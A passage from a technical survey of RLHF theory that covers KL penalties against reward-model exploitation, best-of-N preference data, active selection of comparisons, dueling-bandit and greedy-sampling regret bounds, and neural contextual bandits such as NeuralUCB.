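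For example, suppose the learned score of a response from the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. A policy that produces scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses, instead of once in 100 million, raises its average score by about 20, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.01. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gets the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00015. C(π) is about 100 in both cases, so a χ² penalty would be substantial even though the KL penalty is close to zero.

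Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself light-tailed and has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring sequences on one of the models. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its responses would gain only 0.026 in reward for a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of true quality in practice.

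The direction of the divergence matters too. In a continued-training experiment in *ARMOR* (2026), raising the penalty weight to 0.1 only delayed instability. *ARMOR* attributes this to the penalty not accounting for responses that the policy stops producing, so a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already produces them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more generally that a KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct the reward, and notes that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

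### What best-of-N comparisons cover

Developers often build preference data by drawing N responses, marking the best as preferred, and pairing it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. A larger N gives better preferred responses but narrower coverage. Both responses in a pair come from the bottom half of the quality range only if all N draws fall there, which has probability 1/4 for N = 2 and 1/65,536 for N = 16.

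*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses the trade-off in a simplified version, where the rejected response is an independent draw. The Bradley–Terry fit then recovers the correct ranking, but the fitted reward differences depend on N. If each individual response has low probability, the fitted difference between responses at quantiles F and F′ is about (N − 1) log(F/F′). Between the 90th and 50th percentiles, it is 0.6 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. Larger differences make it less likely that an estimation error reverses the ranking, but coverage can shrink exponentially in N. The paper measures coverage by dividing the average squared disagreement between two reward functions on the training pairs by that on the test pairs, and taking the smallest such ratio over all pairs of reward functions in the class.

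The accuracy bound treats the largest allowed reward as a constant. But the reward class must contain the fitted reward, whose differences grow with N, so the largest allowed reward must grow too, and the bound's unspecified constant may grow with it. In the logistic model, the slope at a reward difference of 8.8 is only about 0.00015.

On synthetic data, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values with 8,192 or more comparisons, and at 131,072 comparisons it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. The second experiment used a frozen language model with a linear reward head, prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and another reward model as the judge. Larger N again helped when comparisons were scarce, but with more comparisons small N caught up without overtaking it. Using 8,192 comparisons with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 with N = 16 and required half as many generated responses.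 Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage mattered less in this experiment because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all responses. Both experiments measured ranking accuracy, not the quality of a policy trained on the reward.

### Several preference sources

Sometimes one group's preferences define the goal and another's set a constraint. Latham and Moharrami maximise the first group's average reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the second group's average reward above a threshold. They apply Lemma 3.1 to each group's data and divide δ between the two applications. The two groups may judge the same pairs, and their answers need not be independent.

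An error of at most ε₁ in the first reward adds at most ε₁²/(2τ) to the shortfall, and this bound falls like 1/n. The bound is quadratic because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little. An error ε₂ in the second reward moves the boundary of the allowed policies, and its contribution to the shortfall generally falls only like 1/√n. A conservative version of the algorithm raises the threshold by ε₂, so any policy it returns meets the original constraint whenever the confidence sets are valid. It returns no policy if it can't find one that meets the higher threshold.

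Latham and Moharrami note that, because comparisons determine only reward differences, the threshold could instead be a required improvement over the reference policy, though this would be a different constraint.

The experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and 768 features from a frozen text encoder. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to almost zero, but this estimate came from the same fitted reward models that guided the policy. The larger fitted weight vector had length 116. If the limit B is set to that length, reward differences could reach 232 and 1/γ would exceed 10¹⁰⁰, so Lemma 3.1 would give no useful guarantee for this policy.

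### How much reward a dataset can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, limit the gain from M comparisons however cleverly a developer uses them. In their model, every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, the expected gain over that policy is at most

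σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

For the KL limit, a standard entropy inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many Gaussian variables is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. For some choices of pairs, a policy can achieve a gain of the same order.

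With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit is 3.6σ, and increasing the KL budget beyond 6.4 does not raise this limit. Choosing the best of about 1,600 responses uses a KL budget of about 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Returns clearly diminished, but √(log M) and log M fit that model's results almost equally well. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger models with noiseless labels.

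This limit is much more pessimistic than the linear theory, where the error along well-covered directions falls like 1/√n and enough comparisons reveal the reward of every response. The difference arises because the limit assumes independent rewards, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. The proof also assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards, so it does not apply when a team uses early labels to decide which pairs to compare next.

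## Choosing which comparisons to collect

When a developer can request new comparisons, every requested pair enters the design matrix, so the elliptical potential lemma applies again. With a suitable selection rule, the lemma also bounds the norm at pairs that no judge has labelled.

### Requesting the widest pair

Suppose a developer has a pool of unlabelled pairs, each of two responses to the same prompt, and each pair's feature difference x has length at most 1. The developer starts with V₀ = λI, where λ ≥ 1, and in round t requests a label for the pair whose feature difference xₜ has the largest norm √(xᵀVₜ₋₁⁻¹x) in the pool. Let uₜ be the square of that norm.

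1. New observations only add to V, so the norm of any fixed pair can never grow.
2. Since xₜ had the largest norm in its round, every pair x in the pool satisfies xᵀVₙ⁻¹x ≤ xᵀVₜ₋₁⁻¹x ≤ uₜ for every t up to n.
3. The final squared norm of x is therefore no larger than the average of u₁, …, uₙ, and the lemma bounds their sum.

After n labels, every pair in the pool, labelled or not, satisfies

xᵀVₙ⁻¹x ≤ (2d/n) log(1 + n/(dλ)).

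With d = 20, n = 50,000 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0063, so no norm exceeds about 0.08. Averaging log(1 + uₜ) instead of uₜ removes the factor of 2 and lowers this limit to 0.056. If the pool consists of 20 perpendicular unit vectors, the rule cycles through them and the final norm is 0.02.

The width is the norm multiplied by the radius. For reward differences up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the calculation behind the earlier table of widths gives a radius of about 33. A norm of 0.08 then gives a width of 2.6, which is more than the largest possible error of 2, while a norm of 0.02 gives 0.66. The formula is useful for planning, but the developer should compute the actual norms after collecting the data.

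These norms depend only on the features, so the developer can choose all 50,000 pairs before collecting any labels. The simpler bounds for fixed data then remain valid.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use the same idea but weight each comparison by the slope of the logistic function at its estimated reward difference. The weights change with the estimate, so a norm can grow again and step 1 fails. They therefore score responses with the average of the estimates from all T rounds. The error of each estimate is at most the radius times the largest norm in that round, and the lemma bounds the average of these products. The resulting policy's shortfall on its worst prompt is of order d/√(γT), up to logarithms and powers of the limit on the length of θ*. An earlier active method by Mehta and colleagues had 1/γ in place of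 1/√γ.

The proof requires the pool to contain every pair of responses the policy might choose between. A language model trained on the result will write new responses, which may lie outside the pool. If a new feature difference is the sum of k differences from the pool, its norm is at most k times the largest norm in the pool. Without some relation like this, the proof gives no guarantee for pairs outside the pool.

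### What random selection can miss

Das and colleagues also construct a case in which random selection fails. Each of N prompts has two responses, and the better response has an advantage of log(N − 1) at every prompt. The feature difference is (1, 0) at every prompt except one, where it is (−½, √3/2). If T is much smaller than N, a random sample of T prompts probably misses the unusual one, and the judges probably prefer the better response every time. The estimate then puts all its weight on the first feature, which reverses the ranking at the unusual prompt. With N = 100,000 and T = 1,000, this reversal happens with probability at least 98%. Largest-width selection would request the unusual prompt by its second comparison.

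The loss is 11.5 at the unusual prompt but about 0.0001 when averaged over all prompts. The example is therefore a reason to select comparisons actively when rare prompts matter, but it gives little information about average performance.

The experiments used a batch version with the unweighted matrix V. On film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and a sentiment classifier as the judge, a reward model trained on a selected 5% of the 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with a selected 10% beat one trained with a random 40% in 60% of comparisons. The win rate was also 60% on dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, but Das and colleagues had increased the share of pairs with nearly equal rewards in that training pool, which they expected to hurt random selection. The batch version chose the pairs with the highest norms without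 updating V between choices, so near-duplicates could fill a batch. Updating V after each choice would avoid this and needs no labels.

### Four rules applied to the same prompt

Largest-width selection ignores how good the responses are. Suppose a prompt has four responses, scored relative to a common reference response with independent Gaussian errors. A has an estimated score of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, B has 0.8 with 0.3, C has −1.0 with 0.6, and D has −1.5 with 0.5. The table uses intervals of two standard errors and, for the last rule, a uniform reference policy with a KL penalty of weight τ = 0.5.

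| Rule | Pair compared |
| --- | --- |
| Largest width | C and D |
| Optimistic pair | A and B |
| Thompson sampling | A and B in 39% of rounds, one response twice in 61% |
| Sampling from the current policy | A and B in 47% of rounds, one response twice in 50% |

The optimistic rule comes from Saha and Gopalan (2020), *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions (here, responses) per round and observes only which one wins. Regret is how far the two actions fall short of the best one, on average. Comparing the response with the highest upper limit against itself would yield no information, so the rule lists every response that could still be the best, meaning that its optimistic advantage over each rival is positive. It then compares the two responses on that list whose relative advantage has the widest confidence interval.

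If the confidence set is valid, the best response is on the list. Any other listed response has a positive optimistic advantage over the best one, so its true shortfall is at most twice the width of the pair they form. The pair actually compared is at least as wide, so the regret in each round is at most twice its width, and the lemma bounds the total regret by order d√T. The radius contains the inverse of the smallest slope, and the method first compares random pairs until V covers every direction. Saha and Gopalan also prove a lower bound of order √(dT). A second algorithm, which eliminates responses in stages, matches this bound up to logarithms and a factor of √(log K) for K responses.

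Thompson sampling draws from the posterior twice, once to pick each response. In practice, one can redraw if both picks are the same. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) adds an exploration term suited to pairs and proves regret of order d√T. Its algorithm had much lower regret than earlier ones on synthetic data. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) replaces T in the regret bound with the summed variance of the comparisons, so regret is only of order d when the judges' choices are deterministic.

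Low regret matters when the people who judge the responses are also the users who receive them. A team that pays annotators loses nothing by showing them two bad responses. It may prefer to compare the pair with the largest width if it needs accurate scores everywhere, but if it only needs to find good responses, comparing C with D is mostly a waste.

### Avoiding an exponential cost in the reward range

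Comparisons between very unequal responses carry little information, so choosing pairs that are closer in reward can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a developer wants to measure a reward difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.5. By the large-sample formula, comparing the two responses directly takes about 88,000 labels. If four intermediate responses split the gap into five steps of 2, comparing neighbours takes about 950 labels in total.

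Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, present SE-POPO, an algorithm that finds such intermediate responses during training. Earlier bounds for online RLHF grew exponentially with the reward range R_max. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a real weakness in methods that compare the current policy's response with one from a weak reference policy. The current policy soon wins almost every comparison, even if it is still far from the best, and the labels no longer help improve it.

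Optimistic methods before SE-POPO fit a reward function by maximising the likelihood of the labels plus a bonus for a high achievable reward. SE-POPO instead gives a bonus for a high predicted probability of beating a second policy, the sampler, which supplies the other response in each comparison. It also periodically replaces the sampler with the policy it has just learned.

The proof uses the gap in win probability to bound the gap in reward. If a response's reward exceeds that of the sampler's response by at most 1, the reward gap between it and the best response is at most 20R_max times the gap between their probabilities of beating the sampler. The condition is needed because two responses that are both far better than the sampler's have nearly the same win probability, even if their rewards differ. A poor sampler violates this condition, but training against it still produces a policy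 that is better by a constant amount. Replacing the sampler with the newly trained policy about R_max times is therefore enough to make it good.

The number of samples needed for an average shortfall of ε is of order dR_max⁷/ε², up to logarithms and the log of the number of candidate reward functions. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, compared with about 485 million for 1/γ². The gain at this range is therefore moderate, and unknown constants could change it, but it grows quickly for larger ranges.

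The theorem assumes realizability, a very small KL penalty and a bounded divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. It also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and both responses. A linear reward passed through the logistic function does not generally satisfy this, so d is not the dimension used in the earlier sections. An appendix extends the result to other classes using a more general complexity measure.

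In the experiments, a reward model judged the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training. On held-out prompts, the final win rate was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO (an earlier optimistic method) and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which has no bonus. Their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark, were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1 respectively. The implementation omitted part of the bonus because sampling new responses during optimisation was too slow. The remaining part encourages longer answers.

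A separate test of the sampler used iterative DPO. Drawing both responses from the latest policy gave a third-round win rate of 91.2%, compared with 89.4% when one came from the initial policy. The published average reward for that round is higher when one response came from the initial policy, but this contradicts both the text and the main results, and the two entries look swapped.

### Whether optimism is necessary

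The usual argument for optimism is that a policy that rarely produces the best response may never learn that this response is the best. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 result that, without deliberate exploration, the number of samples needed can be exponential in 1/τ.

Optimistic methods address this in several ways. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus to the estimated reward and draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) pairs the main policy with an "enhancer", a second policy meant to help it learn. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many bonuses are averages over the current policy's responses, which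 are hard to estimate from old data with limited coverage, and proposes a bonus based on the collected data instead.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a bonus is unnecessary for a good rate in T when the objective includes a KL penalty. Their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, computes the optimal policy for that estimate, and compares one of its responses with one from the reference policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, regret grows like the eluder dimension times log T. They prove the same rate for general preference models. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension. For N candidate reward functions, their Bradley–Terry bound is of order

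(1/τ) · e^(2/τ) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The proof is short, and easiest to follow with numerical grades:

1. The penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so the loss in round t is at most 1/τ times the average squared error of the estimated reward, taken under a policy that is optimal for some mixture of the estimated and true rewards.
2. With high probability, the squared errors of the current estimate, averaged under each past policy and then summed over rounds, stay below a multiple of log(NT/δ).
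3. Every policy involved is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/τ) for some r between 0 and 1. The probabilities that two such policies give to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/τ). The average squared error in round t is therefore at most of order e^(2/τ) log(NT/δ)/t.
4. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives log T.

Removing optimism introduces the exponential factor into the regret bound. Wu and colleagues state it as e^(1/τ), but Wang and colleagues trace the constants in the 2025 proofs and find e^(2/τ)/τ for the Bradley–Terry model and a term of order e^(9/τ)/τ³ for general preferences. Their own bound for general preferences has the factor e^(3/τ)/τ. They also analyse optimistic algorithms, whose regret is at most of order min(D/τ, √(DT)), where D is the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling has the better bound if e^(2/τ) log T is less than D. For D = 4,096 and T = 5,000, ignoring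 constants, this requires τ above about 0.32.

Real language models may be far from that regime. Ye and colleagues cite measurements from RLHF training in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the initial policy's exceeded e²⁵. With rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal policy can have such ratios only if τ is at most 0.04, which makes e^(2/τ) at least 5 × 10²¹.

The logarithmic rate is also for regularised regret, which compares a policy with the best one after subtracting the KL penalty from both. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good response once in 1,000 times. At τ = 1, a policy with zero regularised regret produces it only 0.27% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires τ of about 0.11, which makes e^(2/τ) roughly 80 million. The bound is very loose here, since sampling from the reference policy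 would find the good response after about 1,000 draws on average. But a rarer good response would take longer to find, and favouring it would require a smaller τ.

The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. A strong penalty keeps the target policy close to the reference policy, which is random enough to provide the necessary exploration. When the penalty is weak, the available guarantees are better for optimistic methods, although Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor in their greedy bound is necessary.

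Simulations show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on numerical rewards with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, while the optimistic algorithm did better when the penalty was very weak. Wu and colleagues simulated preference feedback with six actions and τ = 1, and greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. The penalty strength at which the two approaches perform equally well evidently depends on the problem and on the size of the bonus.

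### Selection rules on language-model data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine selection rules on the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote responses. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model predicted the rewards, and the spread of its predictions was used to estimate uncertainty. A rule then picked two responses, a language model judged them, and the ensemble was retrained on all the labels collected so far.

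Three of the rules come from work on dueling bandits. InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability is most uncertain, much like largest-width selection. DTS is a form of Thompson sampling. MaxMinLCB uses lower confidence limits to pick a strong response and its toughest rival. Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that select pairs with large differences in quality. DRTS draws two samples from the reward posterior and picks the best response under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic difference, which would be B and D in the four-response example.

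To evaluate each dataset, Melikidze and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on it twice, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for the reward model as insignificant.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
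| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's rule (best of four and a random other) | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin (best and worst of all) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (a large and a small Qwen model) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

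All three bandit rules (InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB) did worse than random selection for DPO. For reward models, InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random selection, just short of the threshold, while DTS and MaxMinLCB scored clearly lower. These two rules found good responses but often compared two strong ones, and Melikidze and colleagues conclude that such pairs give a weak training signal.

In the logistic model, by contrast, near-even pairs are the most informative. One likely reason for the difference is that DPO trains directly on the two responses, so it benefits from a clear contrast between good and bad. Another is that a reward model trained only on strong answers has little basis for recognising weak ones. The theory also holds the features fixed, whereas this evaluation trained the whole model.

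Training with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 chosen at random, by UltraFeedback's rule or by the bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the complete dataset without active selection. The ranking of the selection rules also depended on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection and DTS did much better on large datasets, while DeltaQwen fell well behind. Active selection needs fewer labels but more computation than a standard pipeline, because it generates 30 responses per prompt. In these experiments, Melikidze and colleagues also computed the judge's scores for every response in advance to compare the rules.

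## Extending the bound to neural networks

The linear proof no longer applies once a developer trains the whole network, because the features then change with the labels. The usual fix is to make the network so wide that training hardly changes its features. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) uses this idea to prove a regret bound for NeuralUCB, an optimistic algorithm that learns from numerical grades.

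### Why a very wide network is almost linear

Let f(x; θ) be the network's score for an input x, where θ lists all the weights, and let θ₀ be their random starting values. Near θ₀, the score is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + ⟨g(x), θ − θ₀⟩,

where g(x) is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each weight at θ₀. This is a linear model with g(x) as the feature vector, and it has as many features as the network has weights. Zhou and colleagues choose the starting weights so that f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input.

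The approximation is only useful if training leaves θ near θ₀. NeuralUCB minimises half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of (mλ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where m is the width, the number of units in each hidden layer. If all t grades lie between 0 and 1, this total is at most t/2 at the start, and training lowers it. The penalty is then also at most t/2, so

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ √(t/(mλ)).

The weights of a wide network therefore move very little. The score can still change, because the length of the gradient grows like √m. For a fixed t and depth, the gradient changes only by a fraction of order m^(−1/6). Halving this fraction requires a network 64 times as wide, which is why the theorem requires such large widths.

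The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients, divided by m, in the limit of infinite width. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, give a formula for two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, z). For inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, it simplifies to

k(φ) = [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ]/π.

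This similarity equals 2 for identical inputs and about 0.32 for perpendicular ones. If the learner chooses among K actions in each of T rounds, there are TK inputs in total. The NTK matrix H lists the similarity of every pair of these inputs.

The main assumption is that the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0, which means that no input's gradient features are a linear combination of the others'. Zhou and colleagues call this assumption mild because it holds whenever no two inputs are parallel. But the size of λ₀ also matters, and near-duplicate inputs make it small. By the formula above, λ₀ is at most 0.085 if two inputs are 10° apart, and at most 0.006 if they are 1° apart.

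Under this assumption, Lemma 5.1 shows that a wide enough network can represent any reward function on the list of inputs. The TK gradient vectors are linearly independent, so some weight vector θ* solves all the equations ⟨g(xᵢ), θ* − θ₀⟩ = h(xᵢ), where h is the true reward. It also satisfies

√m ‖θ* − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2**h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**),

where **h** is the vector of the TK true rewards. Linear algebra thus replaces the realizability assumption, but only for inputs on the list. For any other input, θ* may predict the wrong reward. The lemma also assumes a list that does not depend on the random starting weights. If a policy finds outputs by optimising against the network, those outputs do depend on the starting weights.

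### The confidence set and the effective dimension

Ridge regression on the gradient features at θ₀ would have the usual linear ellipsoid as its confidence set. NeuralUCB departs from ridge regression in two ways. It trains the network by gradient descent, and it builds its design matrix Z from the gradients of the current network. Lemma 5.2 shows that both differences become negligible as m grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ* then lies in an ellipsoid around the trained weights in every round, with a radius of approximately

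βₜ = R√(log(det Zₜ/λᵖ) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λ·S.

Here p is the number of weights, R is the noise level and S is any upper bound on √(2**h**ᵀH⁻¹**h**). The formula is the same as in the linear case. The width at x is βₜ√(g(x)ᵀZₜ⁻¹g(x)/m), where g(x) is the gradient at the current weights.

As with other kernels, the bound can use the log-determinant instead of the number of features. Lemma 5.4 limits the log-determinant to at most D = log det(I + H/λ), plus an error that vanishes with width. Eigenvalues of H far below λ add almost nothing to D. The effective dimension is

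d̃ = D / log(1 + TK/λ).

If the kernel corresponds to only q features, d̃ is at most q. Theorem 4.5 then bounds the regret by

3√T · √(D + 2) · [R√(D + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2√λ·S + e] + 1,

where e is an error from incomplete training. For a fixed S, this is of order d̃√T up to logarithms, like the linear bound with d̃ in place of d.

According to the paper's abstract, the method assumes only that the reward is bounded. However, the √T rate also requires S to stay bounded as inputs accumulate, which it does if the reward function has a finite norm in the kernel's function space. For an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1, S can be as large as √(2TK/λ₀), which is about 2,800 for T = 10,000, K = 4 and λ₀ = 0.01.

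### The theorem's network and the one in the experiments

Lemma 5.2 requires a width m of at least a constant times T⁷λ⁻⁷L²¹(log m)³, where L is the number of layers. For T = 10,000, L = 2 and λ = 1, this is about 10⁴⁰ units, ignoring the unknown constant. The full proof requires an even wider network. One supporting lemma needs a width of order T¹⁰, and the last step needs a width of order T¹⁹ to keep an error term of order T^(19/6)m^(−1/6) bounded.

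Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the width condition is probably not tight, and their experiments used much smaller networks.

| | Theorem, T = 10,000 | Synthetic data | Real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width | About 10⁴⁰ | 20 | 100 |
| Radius | The formula for βₜ | Constant, best of four values | Tuned constant |
| Matrix Z | Full | Full, 420 × 420 | Diagonal only |
| Retraining | Every round | Every 50 rounds | Every 100 rounds after round 2,000 |
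| Gradient steps per retraining | About 580,000 | t in round t | 1,000 |

The figure of 580,000 steps assumes S = 1 and again omits a constant. At a width of 20 and with λ = 1, the limit √(t/(mλ)) on how far the weights move reaches 22 after 10,000 rounds, while the starting weight vector has a length of about 6.5. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a network this narrow stays near its starting point.

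Using only the diagonal of Z can make widths far too small. Suppose two gradient features always take the same value, so all 100 observations equal (1, 1). With λ = 1, the full inverse matrix gives (1, −1) a norm of 1.41, because the data contain no information about that direction, while the diagonal version gives 0.14. The shortcut is used to save storage. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, a network of width 100 has about 784,000 weights, so the full matrix would have about 6 × 10¹¹ entries.

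NeuralUCB still had substantially lower regret than the linear algorithm, and lower regret than an otherwise identical network that explored at random. It also beat NeuralUCB₀, a variant that keeps the gradient features fixed at θ₀. This suggests that the trained networks did better because their features changed, although the theory describes NeuralUCB₀ more closely than NeuralUCB. Like the earlier test of OFUL, the experiments measured only regret.

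### When the bound is larger than any possible regret

The bound can be uninformative even when the network is enormous. Every eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀, so D is at least TK log(1 + λ₀/λ). For T = 10,000, K = 4, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.01, this minimum is 398, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 38. With R = 1, the leading term of the regret bound alone is then 3 × 100 × 398, or about 119,000, whereas no algorithm's regret can exceed 10,000 because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

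In this example, the leading term falls below 10,000 only if D is less than about 33, so any λ₀ above about 0.0008 makes the bound useless. A smaller λ₀ avoids this problem but requires a wider network. Lemma 5.1 requires about 4 × 10²⁹ units at λ₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and each tenfold reduction in λ₀ multiplies that by 10,000.

The linear bound was also uninformative after 10,000 rounds in the earlier ten-feature example, but it improved with more data. Here, if λ₀ stays fixed, D grows in proportion to T and the regret bound grows like T^(3/2).

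The individual widths have the same problem. If each input contains something that the others do not reveal, observing the others always leaves some uncertainty about it. In the infinite-width limit, the squared norm at an unobserved input is at least λ₀/λ, so the norm is at least 0.1 in the example. The log-determinant for the 10,000 chosen inputs is at least 99.5, and the theorem requires S to be at least 1 when λ = 1. With δ = 0.05, the radius is then at least 11.3 and the width at every new input is at least 1.13, so the interval covers the whole range of possible rewards.

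Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, prove a related worst-case result that, for some reward functions, the NeuralUCB bound grows at least in proportion to T, whatever the value of λ. An eigenvector of H whose eigenvalue is large compared with λ increases the bound through D. If the eigenvalue is small, any component of the reward vector along that eigenvector increases the bound through S. A reward vector with a substantial component along every eigenvector therefore makes the bound large for every λ.

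The paper describes this vector as being at 45° to every eigenvector. This is impossible with more than two inputs because the squared cosines must sum to 1. The proof only needs each component to stay above a constant, which is possible because the length of the reward vector can grow with the number of inputs.

The result concerns the upper bound, and the algorithm's actual regret may be much lower. But for some reward functions, no algorithm can avoid linear regret. Suppose that there are two actions per round, all the inputs are perpendicular, and a separate coin flip made in advance sets the reward of each input to 0 or 1. Past rewards then contain no information about future ones. Any algorithm earns ½ per round on average, while the better action earns ¾, so the expected regret is T/4. Any guarantee of √T regret therefore has to exclude such reward functions. Theorem 4.5 is consistent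 with this, because S grows like √T for them.

### Replies to the worst-case result

One option is to raise λ, which the theorem allows. This reduces D but increases the term √λ·S. In the example with λ₀ = 0.01 and S = 1, the regret bound computed from the lower limit on D is smallest when λ is about 70, where it is still about 17,000. Raising λ to that value also cuts the width required by Lemma 5.2 from 10⁴⁰ to about 10²⁷ units, but it doesn't change the 4 × 10²⁹ units required by Lemma 5.1.

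If the eigenvalues of H fall exponentially, few of them contribute to D, and d̃ grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. But λ₀ then becomes exponentially small, so the required width, which grows like 1/λ₀⁴, becomes exponentially large.

For ReLU networks, the known guarantees on D are much weaker. Salgia and colleagues report that the best known upper bound for general inputs is of order T^((d−1)/d), where d is the number of input coordinates. With 20 coordinates, the NeuralUCB regret bound is then of order T^1.45. D may be much smaller for real inputs, for example if they lie close to a low-dimensional subspace of the kernel's feature space.

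Deb and colleagues avoid confidence widths in their analysis. Their algorithm, NeuSquareCB, predicts the loss of every action and is less likely to choose an action the further its predicted loss is above the lowest. They state a regret bound of order √(KT), up to logarithms, that contains neither the effective dimension nor any norm of the reward function. But the coin-flip example satisfies their assumptions, with a λ₀ that does not shrink as T grows, and rules out such a bound.

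The likely error is in a step that adds a small random perturbation to the network's output so that the loss has a unique minimum. In most directions, the perturbation adds curvature of order only 1/√m, but the proof uses a growth constant that does not shrink with m. The experiments left out the perturbation, and their results don't depend on the proof. In them, a second algorithm, NeuFastCB, had the lowest regret on all six datasets, even though the test deliberately oversampled classes on which the learner performed badly. But neither algorithm produces an interval for an individual score, so neither can replace a confidence bound on a reward model.

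### Splitting the data

As in the linear case, restricting adaptivity can remove the log-determinant from the radius. SupNeuralUCB (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) sorts the rounds into levels so that the choice of inputs within a level does not depend on that level's grades.

Salgia and colleagues prove a narrower interval for inputs chosen independently of the noise. For λ = 1, its radius is S + 2R√(log(1/δ)), plus terms that vanish with enough width and training. With S = R = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4.5, compared with at least 11.3 for the adaptive radius in the example. The smaller radius holds for each input separately, and dividing δ among all 40,000 inputs to cover them at once raises it to about 8.4.

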